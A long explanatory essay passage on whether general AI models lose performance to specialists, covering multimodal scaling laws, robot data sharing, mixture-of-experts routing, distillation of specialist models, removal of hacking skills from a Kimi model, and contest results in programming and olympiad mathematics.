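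To cover four times as many languages without losing quality, a company would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data, which is 32 percent less data per language. Training would take about 3.8 times as much computation, compared with four times as much for four separate models of the original size. Sharing one model therefore saves very little computation, but the company would have one slightly larger model to store and run instead of four.

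### Adding pictures and sound

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, predict the loss for text, images and sound separately, so an average can't hide a loser. Leaving out an adjustment for repeated data, their law for one kind of data, m, is

Lₘ = Eₘ + Aₘ / [N · exp(cₘ(1 − hₘ))]^αₘ + Bₘ / [Dₘ · exp(Σ vₖₘ hₖ)]^βₘ

Here hₘ is m's share of the training data, and the sum covers every other kind of data, k. cₘ measures how sharing affects the capacity available to m, and vₖₘ measures whether data of kind k helps or hinders learning m. Negative values mean harm.

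All three values of c were negative in their experiments, which used models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. If text makes up a tenth of the data, the model predicts text about as well as a model with 66 percent as many parameters. The figure is 47 percent for images and only 19 percent for sound. Images also hindered the learning of text, and in a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, they cancelled the benefit of about 50 billion text tokens. Sound had no reliable effect on the learning of text or images, but images greatly hindered the learning of sound.

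This revises the 2023 account. When both c and v are negative, as they are for text and images, the joint model performs worse than a separate model with the same number of parameters and the same data of that kind. The gap shrinks as the models and their data grow, but the joint model never does better. Eight of the law's nine predictions for three larger or differently trained models were accurate to within 2.6 percent. Khandelwal and colleagues warn that the numbers depend on choices such as how they turned images into tokens.

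The effect also depends on the task. Khandelwal and colleagues analysed two uses of images separately and found that text helped the model describe images (v = 0.40) but hindered it in generating them (v = −0.72). "Images" is therefore too broad a category for a single conclusion, and the same may be true of "languages" or "robots".

### Whether the pictures or the captions do the harm

Pictures usually come with captions, which are written differently from books and articles. If a model gets worse at ordinary text after training on captioned pictures, the cause could be the pictures or the captions.

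Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, separated the effect of pictures from that of their captions by training pairs of models on identical text, including the captions. One model in each pair saw the pictures and the other saw blank placeholders. Their losses on ordinary text never differed by more than about 0.13 percent. The pictures themselves did no measurable harm, but the experiment does not show whether the captions did, because both models read them. The models also never generated pictures, which may explain why Wu and colleagues found less interference than Khandelwal and colleagues did.

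Tong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They trained a model on 520 billion tokens of text and about as many tokens of silent video frames, and it predicted ordinary text at least as well as a model trained on the text alone. Replacing the video with captioned pictures made the text predictions slightly worse, and they suspect the captions were the cause.

Training with pictures also improved performance on some text-only tasks. Wu and colleagues tested their largest pair of models on written puzzles about space, such as keeping track of where objects are or finding a route. The model trained with pictures did better on several types of puzzle, though not consistently on questions about geometry or everyday physics.

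Tong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against a general rule that specialised data is best. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about pictures. They trained other models on 20 billion tokens of these plus 80 billion of video, captioned pictures or plain text. All the mixed models answered questions about pictures better than the specialist. In a test of predicting what a moving robot would see next, a model whose training data was only 1 percent navigation did about as well as models with much more navigation data. LeCun co-wrote both this paper and the one by Goldfeder and colleagues. The two papers are compatible, because looking at pictures and answering questions about them have far more in common than proteins and laundry.

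The order of training also affects the result. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford trained several models on a trillion tokens each but introduced images at different points. The longer a model trained on text alone, the worse it later performed on most visual tasks, and the less of its attention it gave to the image when answering. The researchers also trained models on text, picture description and picture generation one after another, in all six orders. On visual tasks, no order matched training on all three together, partly because the models forgot what they had learned earlier.

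### Robots

Sharing one network is harder with robots because their bodies differ. Ai, Christensen and Su (2026) point out in *Intelligence Across Embodiments* that language models are trained on different texts in the same languages, whereas each robot has, in effect, its own vocabulary of sensations and movements. The tokens that lift one robot's arm may swing another's into a wall. Robots sometimes also need different strategies for the same task. One may be able to shake a crumpled shirt open, while a weaker one has to unfold it slowly. But robot data is scarce, so there is more to gain from sharing it.

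The best-known attempt to share robot data is Open X-Embodiment, for which researchers at 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 types of robot in 2023. According to a survey, *Physical AI* (2026), a network trained on the pooled data, RT-1-X, beat the original laboratory's own method in four of five cases where that laboratory had little data. Where data was plentiful, RT-1-X did not beat the same kind of network trained only on data from the robot in question. The project's researchers reported that a far larger model, RT-2-X, did beat the single-robot network in those cases, and concluded that RT-1-X had been too small. RT-2-X had also learned from text and images on the web, so size may not be the whole explanation. Still, the results fit the expectation that pooling data helps when data is scarce and hurts when the network is too small.

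A network trained on many tasks can do worse than specialists at first, but better than them after further training on a single task. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), one control program learned to move 12 different humanoid robots. It earned about 85 percent as much reward as specialists trained on a single robot each. When the researchers trained copies of it further, each on one robot, the copies earned about 10 percent more than the specialists and learned faster.

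*Being-H0.5* (2026) also found that versions tuned to one robot were best in most categories. But the shared version sometimes completed tasks on a robot called Adam-U that nobody had demonstrated on that robot, although its success rate was low. It had learned those tasks from other robots and had learned to control Adam-U through different tasks, so only the combination was new. Ai and colleagues regard this as an easier test than controlling an entirely unfamiliar robot, and ask researchers to report the two separately.

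Languages show a similar pattern. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on one language with multilingual models trained further on that language. Starting from a multilingual model was better for training runs of up to about 144 billion tokens. Beyond 283 billion, starting from scratch was better for every language they tested.

Shared training can hurt performance when one kind of robot dominates the data. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), four-legged robots gained from shared training on recordings that included many poor attempts, but two-legged robots, which had few similar robots in the data, did much worse than when they trained alone. Shared training did no harm when the recordings came from experts. Conflict over a shared parameter would produce the same harm if most of the examples pushed the parameter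 in one direction.

Selecting training data carefully can reduce the problem, and more robot data is not necessarily better. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) reports that training on demonstrations matched across robots gave a 22.5 percent higher success rate in real-world tests than standard training on large open collections such as Open X-Embodiment.

### Splitting a model again

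Interference can also arise between tasks that all use text. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of language models that users could switch between answering at once and reasoning at length first. The same network had to respond to 17 × 24 with "408" in one mode and a page of working in the other. In July the Qwen team stopped combining the two modes and said it would train separate models for following instructions and for reasoning, to get the best quality from each.

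The new instruction model scored far higher than the old one had with reasoning switched off. But it had also received more training, so the improvement doesn't measure how much the two modes had been interfering with each other. In August 2025, after the split, another Chinese company, DeepSeek, combined the two modes in one model, and Alibaba did so again with Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Either arrangement can evidently produce a good model, and the choice may depend on the training methods available.

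Engineers can also split only part of a network. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token by itself. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* compared several ways of sharing these steps between text and very simple pictures. The results are changes in perplexity relative to a model trained on text alone. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

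| What text and pictures share | Change in perplexity on text |
|---|---|
| Everything | +0.27 |
| Everything except the feed-forward steps | −0.21 |
| Neither feed-forward nor attention steps | −0.05 |
| Almost nothing | about 0 |

With the same data, training on pictures made the network worse at text when text and pictures shared all of its parts, but better when they shared only some. The differences are small, and the researchers used a single random starting point, so chance may account for some of them. The partly split network also had more parameters in total, although it used no more of them for any one token. When the researchers replaced the simple pictures with real photographs, even the partly split network was slightly worse at text (+0.08) than one trained without pictures.

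## Specialised parts inside general models

A network that uses the same attention steps for text and pictures but separate feed-forward steps is partly one mechanism and partly several. Most of the largest language models now split their feed-forward steps too, in a design called a mixture of experts, though their developers let training determine what each part does. Critics of generality cite this design as a sign that supposedly general models are collections of specialists.

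### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from Mistral with eight experts in each of its 32 layers. The router picks two experts per layer for each token, so the model uses only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters on any one token. On most benchmarks it matched or beat Llama 2 70B, which uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token.

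The output of the layer, y, is a weighted sum of the outputs of the chosen experts:

y = Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), where g = Softmax(TopK(x · W))

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point in the network, and Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from it. Multiplying x by the router's parameters, W, gives each expert a score. TopK keeps only the K highest scores. Softmax turns these into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

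Suppose a layer has four experts, K is 2, and each expert outputs one number (real experts output thousands).

| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.73 | 3 | 2.19 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.27 | −1 | −0.27 |
| D | −1.0 | 0 | not computed | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | 1.92 |

The computer saves work by not running experts B and D. The next token may go to those two instead, and the next layer has its own router and experts.

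The router learns its parameters during training along with the rest of the network, and nobody assigns experts to subjects such as chemistry. Without intervention, routers tend to send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use. Recent models have many more experts than Mixtral. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts for the router to choose from. The router selects six for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token.

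### Topics, grammar or single words

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the experts in Mixtral specialise by subject by counting how often the router chose each one for different kinds of text. Biology abstracts, philosophy articles and scientific papers full of formulas all used the experts in very similar proportions. Grammar and layout seemed to matter more. For example, the router often sent the word "self" in Python programs to the same expert, and it did likewise with the spaces that indent code.

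*OLMoE* (2024) describes a much clearer division in a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. If routing did not depend on topic, each expert would receive 12.5 percent of the tokens from any kind of text. But one expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from scientific papers. Other experts specialised in particular words. In a middle layer, the router ranked one expert first for "daughter" 78 percent of the time and for "husband" 70 percent, while another expert received "Sunday", "Christmas" and "rugby".

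The OLMoE researchers applied the same measure to Mixtral and again found little division by topic. They suspect that Mistral built all eight experts from one trained network, so the experts started with the same knowledge and stayed similar. The OLMoE researchers trained their own experts from scratch.

*OpenMoE* (2024) suggested that the router in another model chose experts mainly by the token itself, sending each token to the same few experts whatever the surrounding text. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found that the surrounding text did affect routing in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. In the first layer, "apple" went to much the same experts in everyday text as in computer code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Wang and colleagues think the OpenMoE model had too little training to show this effect.

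Wang and colleagues also explain why experts specialise. The router only multiplies each token's representation by fixed numbers, so tokens with similar representations get similar scores and go to similar experts. The specialisation therefore depends on how the whole network represents text, and need not match any category that people use. In some layers, the model used nearly the same experts when reading passages on unrelated subjects.

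The penalty for uneven use can also prevent experts from specialising by topic. If engineers apply it to small batches of training text and one batch contains only contracts, the router has to spread the contracts over all the experts to avoid the penalty, so none of them can become the legal expert. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on small batches lost all specialisation by topic. Whether a model has a legal expert may therefore depend on a setting that engineers chose for other reasons.

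### Narrow jobs and mixed jobs

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) studied what individual experts do. They found the passages in which an expert changed the network's computation most, and had another language model describe the expert's job in one sentence. The jobs were usually narrower than a subject such as biology, but broader than a reaction to one word. One expert closed brackets in the code for mathematical formulas, another completed the names of chemicals, and a third handled the provinces and districts of Iran.

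They then tested 30 of OLMoE's experts on sentences written to fit the descriptions. For example, an expert that completes common phrases should help to predict "room" in "We need to address the elephant in the room". In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word, far more often than chance, since the router picks any given expert for only about one token in eight. Herbst and colleagues also report that the experts were idle in 80 percent of trials with sentences meant for other experts, but this is weaker support because an expert picked at random would be idle 87.5 percent of the time.

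Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found less clear specialisation. They used a second network to break the model's internal numbers down into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as anatomy or a type of punctuation. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning, then took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert in one layer. Those 20 features would all fall into one group if the expert had a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if they were a random selection. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so the experts were closer to a random assortment than to a single subject.

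Lasy and colleagues argue that combining unrelated subjects in one expert may be a good use of space. Poetry and tax law seldom appear in the same sentence, so one expert can handle both with little interference, whereas two similar subjects would interfere with each other. Herbst and colleagues may have found clearer roles because they described each expert from the passages where it had the greatest effect, which could leave out much of what it usually does.

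### Specialised neurons

The expert may also be the wrong unit to examine. Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, the numbers that a feed-forward network computes on the way to its output. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored every expert's neurons in six models by how much each neuron contributed on a given kind of text, such as medicine, mathematics or code. They then compared the top-scoring 6.25 percent of neurons for different samples.

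| Samples compared | Top neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Same kind of text | 58–74% |
| Different kinds of text | 15–24% |
| Expected by chance | about 6% |

A model therefore has parts for medicine and parts for code, but they don't fill whole experts. Zhou and colleagues looked at neurons that reached the top group for only one kind of text. For each kind, between 13 and 23 percent of the experts had more than their share of these neurons, and together those experts held 66 to 83 percent of them. The router also sent more text of that kind to these experts. An expert can thus be used more for medicine, as some of OLMoE's were for particular subjects, and still do many other jobs.

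Zhou and colleagues compared two ways to shrink a model: removing whole experts, and removing the least important neurons from every expert. On GLM-4.7-Flash, with three quarters of the neurons left, removing neurons from every expert gave an average score 2.9 percentage points higher over eleven tasks. This suggests that experts are not natural units, since removing whole ones should work well if they were.

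The neurons a model uses depend partly on the format of a task as well as its subject. Multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks with the same content shared only 35 percent of their top neurons on average, compared with more than 60 percent for two samples of the same format. A doctor would say choosing a diagnosis from a list and writing one out take the same knowledge, but the models partly use different neurons for them. Different kinds of text still share two to four times as many top neurons as expected by chance, so some neurons serve many purposes.

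### Whether routing concedes the case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that engineers who use routing are admitting that one uniform network cannot do everything well. In their view, models with routers only seem general, and perform best because they have specialised internally.

The evidence from neurons partly supports this. Models use partly separate neurons for different subjects, which is one way to limit interference. But engineers mainly use routers to save computation. To show that dividing the work also makes a model better, researchers would have to train a routed model and an ordinary one on the same data, with the same total number of parameters, and find that the routed one performs better. Mixtral's results against Llama 2 do not show this, because different companies trained the two models on different data.

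In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed rule rather than a learned one assigns tokens to experts. An expert in those layers can still adapt to the tokens it gets, but the rule does not select the expert best suited to each token.

An expert is also very different from a specialist system. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape by itself. An expert in Mixtral is one part of one layer and depends on attention steps that every token shares, so it could not answer any question if it were removed from the model.

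Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an exception that weakens their conclusion. They expect a single system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do worse on proteins than a specialist, unless it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by routing. If a general model beat the specialist, they could say that it had specialised internally, so the result would not count against them. But the exception also allows a company to build one general model and let training produce the specialised parts, as makers of general models already do. A system is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks, and having many specialised parts may widen that range.

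### Shared features and bags of heuristics

If a model were only a bundle of separate skills, each skill would need its own machinery. Researchers can check this by tracing how a model arrives at particular answers, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to reproduce parts of the model's computation using recognisable features, and traced how those features influenced one another. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to see whether its answers changed as expected.

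When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with others for the language of the answer. The proportion of features it shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model. This fits the finding that larger networks suffered less from interference when trained on many languages.

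The model added 36 and 59 in two ways at once. Some features estimated the rough size of the answer, while others computed its last digit from the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The last-digit features were also active in text that contained no explicit sums. For example, they helped predict the year in which a journal volume was published, which the model could work out by adding the volume number to the year the journal began. If the model were a collection of separate programs, with one for sums and another for references, each would have had to learn this rule separately.

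Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues give a less flattering account of the same skill in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They located the neurons that several language models need for arithmetic and examined what activates each one. A typical neuron follows a simple rule. For example, it may respond whenever the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and make every number in that range a more likely output. No neuron works out the answer alone, but the combined effect of dozens of them is usually enough to single it out. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and contrast it with an algorithm such as the column addition that children learn at school.

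The two accounts are compatible, because Claude's rough estimate and its rule for last digits are also heuristics. The journal example shows that a model can reuse a heuristic in a setting very different from an arithmetic lesson. But a collection of heuristics is reliable only for the inputs they cover. A neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with answers in the billions, whereas a child who has learned column addition can add two numbers of any length, given enough paper.

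### Training specialists and merging them

Some companies now deliberately train specialist models and then combine them by distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a simple version. The developers of this Chinese model made three specialists from one pre-trained network: one for reasoning, one for agent work, such as using software tools, and one for general chat. Each learned first from examples and then from rewards. The developers then trained a single model on the specialists' outputs, balancing long chains of reasoning with direct answers so that the model would not produce long reasoning for small talk.

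DeepSeek, another Chinese company, used more than ten specialist models to build DeepSeek-V4. It trained each with examples and rewards from one domain, such as mathematics or programming. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning effort, then combined them into one model with both the quick and slow modes that Alibaba had once split into two products.

DeepSeek's method of merging is called on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answer to a problem. At each token, the training software compares the student's probabilities for what comes next with a specialist's, and adjusts the student to bring them closer. Because the student practises on its own attempts, it gets guidance after its own mistakes, which it would miss if it only studied the specialists' finished answers. The quantity to reduce is

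L = Σ wᵢ · D(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

The weight wᵢ sets how much specialist i counts, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose only two next tokens are possible. The specialist gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5 each. Then D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, D falls to about 0.04. The real calculation covers all roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

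DeepSeek trained its previous model, V3.2, with a stage that mixed rewards from many domains. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation avoids most of the performance loss that often follows from such mixing, or from combining the specialists' parameters directly. This compares ways of merging but doesn't show how close the student comes to its teachers, which matters more for the dispute about generality. If the student matched each specialist in its own field, such as mathematics or programming, putting everything in one network would lose no performance at this stage. Any shortfall would directly measure the loss.

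*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes a smaller project that made five specialists from one model that handles text and images, for jobs such as reading printed text, operating software from screenshots and answering science questions. Each was the best of the five in its own domain and trailed the others elsewhere. However, the two that did best overall had trained on several domains before they specialised.

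Distillation served a related purpose in GLM-5, the successor to GLM-4.5. The model was trained in several stages, and a later stage can erode what a model learned in an earlier one. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a final round of distillation across the stages limited this loss.

These recipes suggest that training on everything at once has drawbacks, since there would otherwise be little reason to train the specialists separately. But unlike AlphaFold, each of these specialists is a slightly changed copy of the same broadly trained model. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that training with rewards changes the parameters so little that rounding them to the usual 16 bits can distort a merged model. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they ranked neurons by importance at successive points in training. From one point to the next, the rankings correlated at 0.84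 to 0.94 during pre-training and at more than 0.99 during post-training, though part of that difference may reflect how much training took place between the points. A company could not use these recipes to do without general models, because every specialist in them starts as one.

The recipes also provide little evidence about tasks they don't cover. Engineers choose the ten or so domains in advance and prepare a specialist for each, as the makers of a multi-purpose system would. Whether the merged model can do other kinds of tasks depends on what it learned in pre-training and on how well the new skills transfer.

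### Removing one ability

Removing an ability from a model is another way to find out how separate it is. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. To make the model less useful to criminals, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training but kept general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the safety measures, though it still did better than its predecessor.

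The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the filtered version kept about nine tenths of the unfiltered version's score.

One explanation is that hacking draws mostly on general skills. A person who can read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input and try one thing after another already has many of the skills needed to break into a program. On this view, only a small part of the ability is specific to hacking, and the rest improves whenever a company makes its model better at programming.

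The filter may also have missed a lot of material about hacking. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says Moonshot filtered the texts used between pre-training and post-training, and the simulated tasks on which the model practised for rewards. If the pre-training text still included discussions of security flaws, the model could have learned about hacking from those. Even an ordinary programming manual explains common flaws so that readers can avoid them. The scores would look much the same whether the model worked out how to attack software from general principles or had read about it.

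The results of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the series, show that hacking skill does not simply rise with other abilities. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the model came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks in July 2026 but lagged far behind them in hacking and mathematics. The American standards agency NIST reports that in tests by the US and British governments, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. Gaps of this size can exist even when benchmark scores have a strong general factor.

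Moonshot's two scores cover only hacking. Telling whether the model has a bundle of separate skills or a shared mechanism would also require both versions' scores on other tasks. If the filtered and unfiltered versions were equally good at ordinary programming, the 9.5-point gap would reflect a skill that engineers can remove by itself. If the filtered version were also worse at programming, the removed material on attacks must have improved more than hacking. Because the weights are public, outsiders can also try to restore the ability with further training. If the filtered model caught up after a few hours of training on hacking tasks, it would probably have had most of the skill all along. If it needed months, it would have lacked something harder to replace.

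## General models compared with specialist systems

Moonshot could compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one because it had trained both. A general model and another company's specialist usually differ in size, training data, computing time and tools as well as breadth, so breadth may explain little of the gap between their scores.

Whether a comparison is fair depends on its purpose. To test whether breadth itself lowers performance, researchers would have to train a broad model and a narrow one with equal computation, and give both the same tools and the same data from the field in question. A bank choosing software needs only the score and price of each product. Most published comparisons are better suited to this second purpose, though many omit the price.

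The tools and software around a general model, known as its harness, can change how it compares with a specialist system. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five language models on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students marked out of 42. GLM 5.2, a general model, scored 20.7 in its maker's harness and 32.0 in another, with no change to the model. A specialist that scored 30 would therefore rank above or below GLM 5.2 depending on the harness.

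### Programming contests

Contestants in programming contests write programs that solve mathematical puzzles within time and memory limits, and hidden tests check the results. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) sets six problems, worth 600 points in total. Each problem has several subtasks, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes o1-ioi, a specialist system that OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI further trained its general reasoning model, o1, on hard programming problems, and engineers wrote a strategy for the contest. The system generated 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on made-up inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It ranked the groups by a score that the engineers had tuned on earlier contests, then submitted the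 best programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

This system scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned about 156. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The model had therefore written many good programs that the strategy did not select.

A later general model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions each. OpenAI's engineers still generated 1,024 programs per problem, but they simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most reasoning. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but obviously correct program and comparing its answers with those of its faster solution.

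Ratings from simulated contests on the website Codeforces show where the specialist's gains came from.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1,807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| The same, with the full contest strategy (o1-ioi) | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, of which 407 came from rules for choosing among programs. The newer general model, o3, scored another 510 points higher without those rules. OpenAI had trained o3 with far more computation than o1, so the comparison shows only that a new general model can overtake an older specialist. To learn whether specialising o3 would have helped, OpenAI would have had to give it the same extra training and contest strategy.

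Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) did make such before-and-after comparisons in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They specialised two general models, a small one called Nano and a large one called Ultra. Both models were trained on solutions written by a stronger general model, and Nano was also trained with reinforcement learning. The scores below are for single attempts at the 2025 IOI problems, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

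| Model | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Nano | 21.7% |
| Nano, specialised | 48.5% |
| Ultra | 45.5% |
| Ultra, specialised on solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.7% |
| Ultra, specialised on solutions by GLM-5.2 | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% |

Specialising helped both models, but helped the smaller one, Nano, much more. Nano's longer training may explain part of the difference. Both versions of the specialised Ultra scored below GLM-5.2, the general model whose solutions they were trained on. A company that could run GLM-5.2 would have had little reason to prefer the specialised Ultra for single attempts.

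Results differ when a model can make many attempts. Ficek and colleagues wrote a procedure that, in each round, generates 200 programs, submits ten that differ widely, and uses their scores to guide the next round. Five rounds raised Ultra's 2025 result from 304 points to 502. During the 2026 contest, they ran an adapted version under the human contestants' limits on time and submissions. It scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27. The contest's organisers did not supervise the run, which used up to 760 specialised chips at once.

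Some of the preparation for that contest may not have improved the score. Beforehand, the researchers had expanded the last round to 1,000 programs and compressed the model, which made it faster but less accurate. Afterwards, they ran their standard procedure five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, a range that includes the live result.

General models can use such procedures too. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold standard on the 2025 problems with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general model. They used a specialised contest strategy without first specialising the model itself for programming.

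OpenAI's entries have moved in the same direction. In July 2026 its system competed against 12 of the world's best programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300. An OpenAI researcher described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it work on many attempts. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), it also won the division for open-ended problems, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. No specialist program took part, so the contest did not directly compare the system with one.

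### Olympiad mathematics

Google DeepMind's entries in the International Mathematical Olympiad went from specialist systems to a mostly general one within a year. Its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialist systems that together earned 28 points, one short of gold.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A language model suggested steps, and a search procedure tried them. AlphaProof then trained the model further on each proof that Lean accepted. It trained this way on millions of problems before the contest, and on variations of the contest problems during it. AlphaGeometry 2, which handled only geometry, paired a language model with a program that derives the consequences of geometric facts. It solved its problem within 19 seconds.

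People had to translate the printed questions into formal language before these systems could work on them. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students work in two sessions of four and a half hours each. The systems solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini earned 35 points on the Olympiad problems, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google also gave this version some specialist preparation: extra training on theorem proving, access to a collection of good solutions, and hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. OpenAI got the same score with what *Notes on Generative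 AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls an experimental general-purpose reasoning model, although former medallists, rather than the Olympiad's own graders, marked its answers.

In July 2026, models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu achieved the first perfect scores under official grading. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 students matched them. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) noted that neither company had published enough detail to compare their models' size, computing resources or number of attempts. Without that information, the scores are not evidence for either general models or specialist systems.

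Nvidia published much more about its own entry. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two mathematical specialists from the general model Ultra and used them alongside the original. The three models wrote 384 attempted proofs of each problem. The two specialists then judged every proof 16 times and listed its faults, and all three models revised the best proofs, for up to eight rounds. Official graders gave the system 30 points, one more than it needed for gold.

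General models seem to have done better on the same problems, and at much lower cost. In the AutoFyn tests, Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in two harnesses. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*, a blog post from a programming-tools company, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a perfect score for $3.23 and Fable 5 a score of 41 for $17.20. Cline took the best of several attempts at each problem, had a language model mark them, and excluded the other attempts from the price. The investor Deedy Das also reported perfect scores for four models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents had marked those solutions too.

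Automatic marking can overstate scores. Both the Nvidia system's own judges and a separate panel of models estimated its score at about 32, two points above the official result. But the general models would still be ahead if their true scores were several points lower than reported.

Nvidia's run used about 4,800 hours of chip time. At an assumed rent of $5 an hour, that is $24,000, thousands of times the cost of Cline's best run with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if Cline's discarded attempts had cost a hundred times as much as the best one, the general model would still have been far cheaper. This is probably because Nvidia started with a weaker general model and made up for it with a lot of searching. Specialising GPT-5.6 Sol might still have improved it, but a contest in which the original already had full marks could not show this.

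### A conjecture in geometry

Research problems leave more room for improvement. One of the best-known is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős found a slightly better arrangement and conjectured that nobody could improve on it much. Specifically, he expected the maximum to be n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

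In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Although this value is small, it stays fixed as n grows, so for large enough n these arrangements have more pairs than the earlier ones by any given factor.

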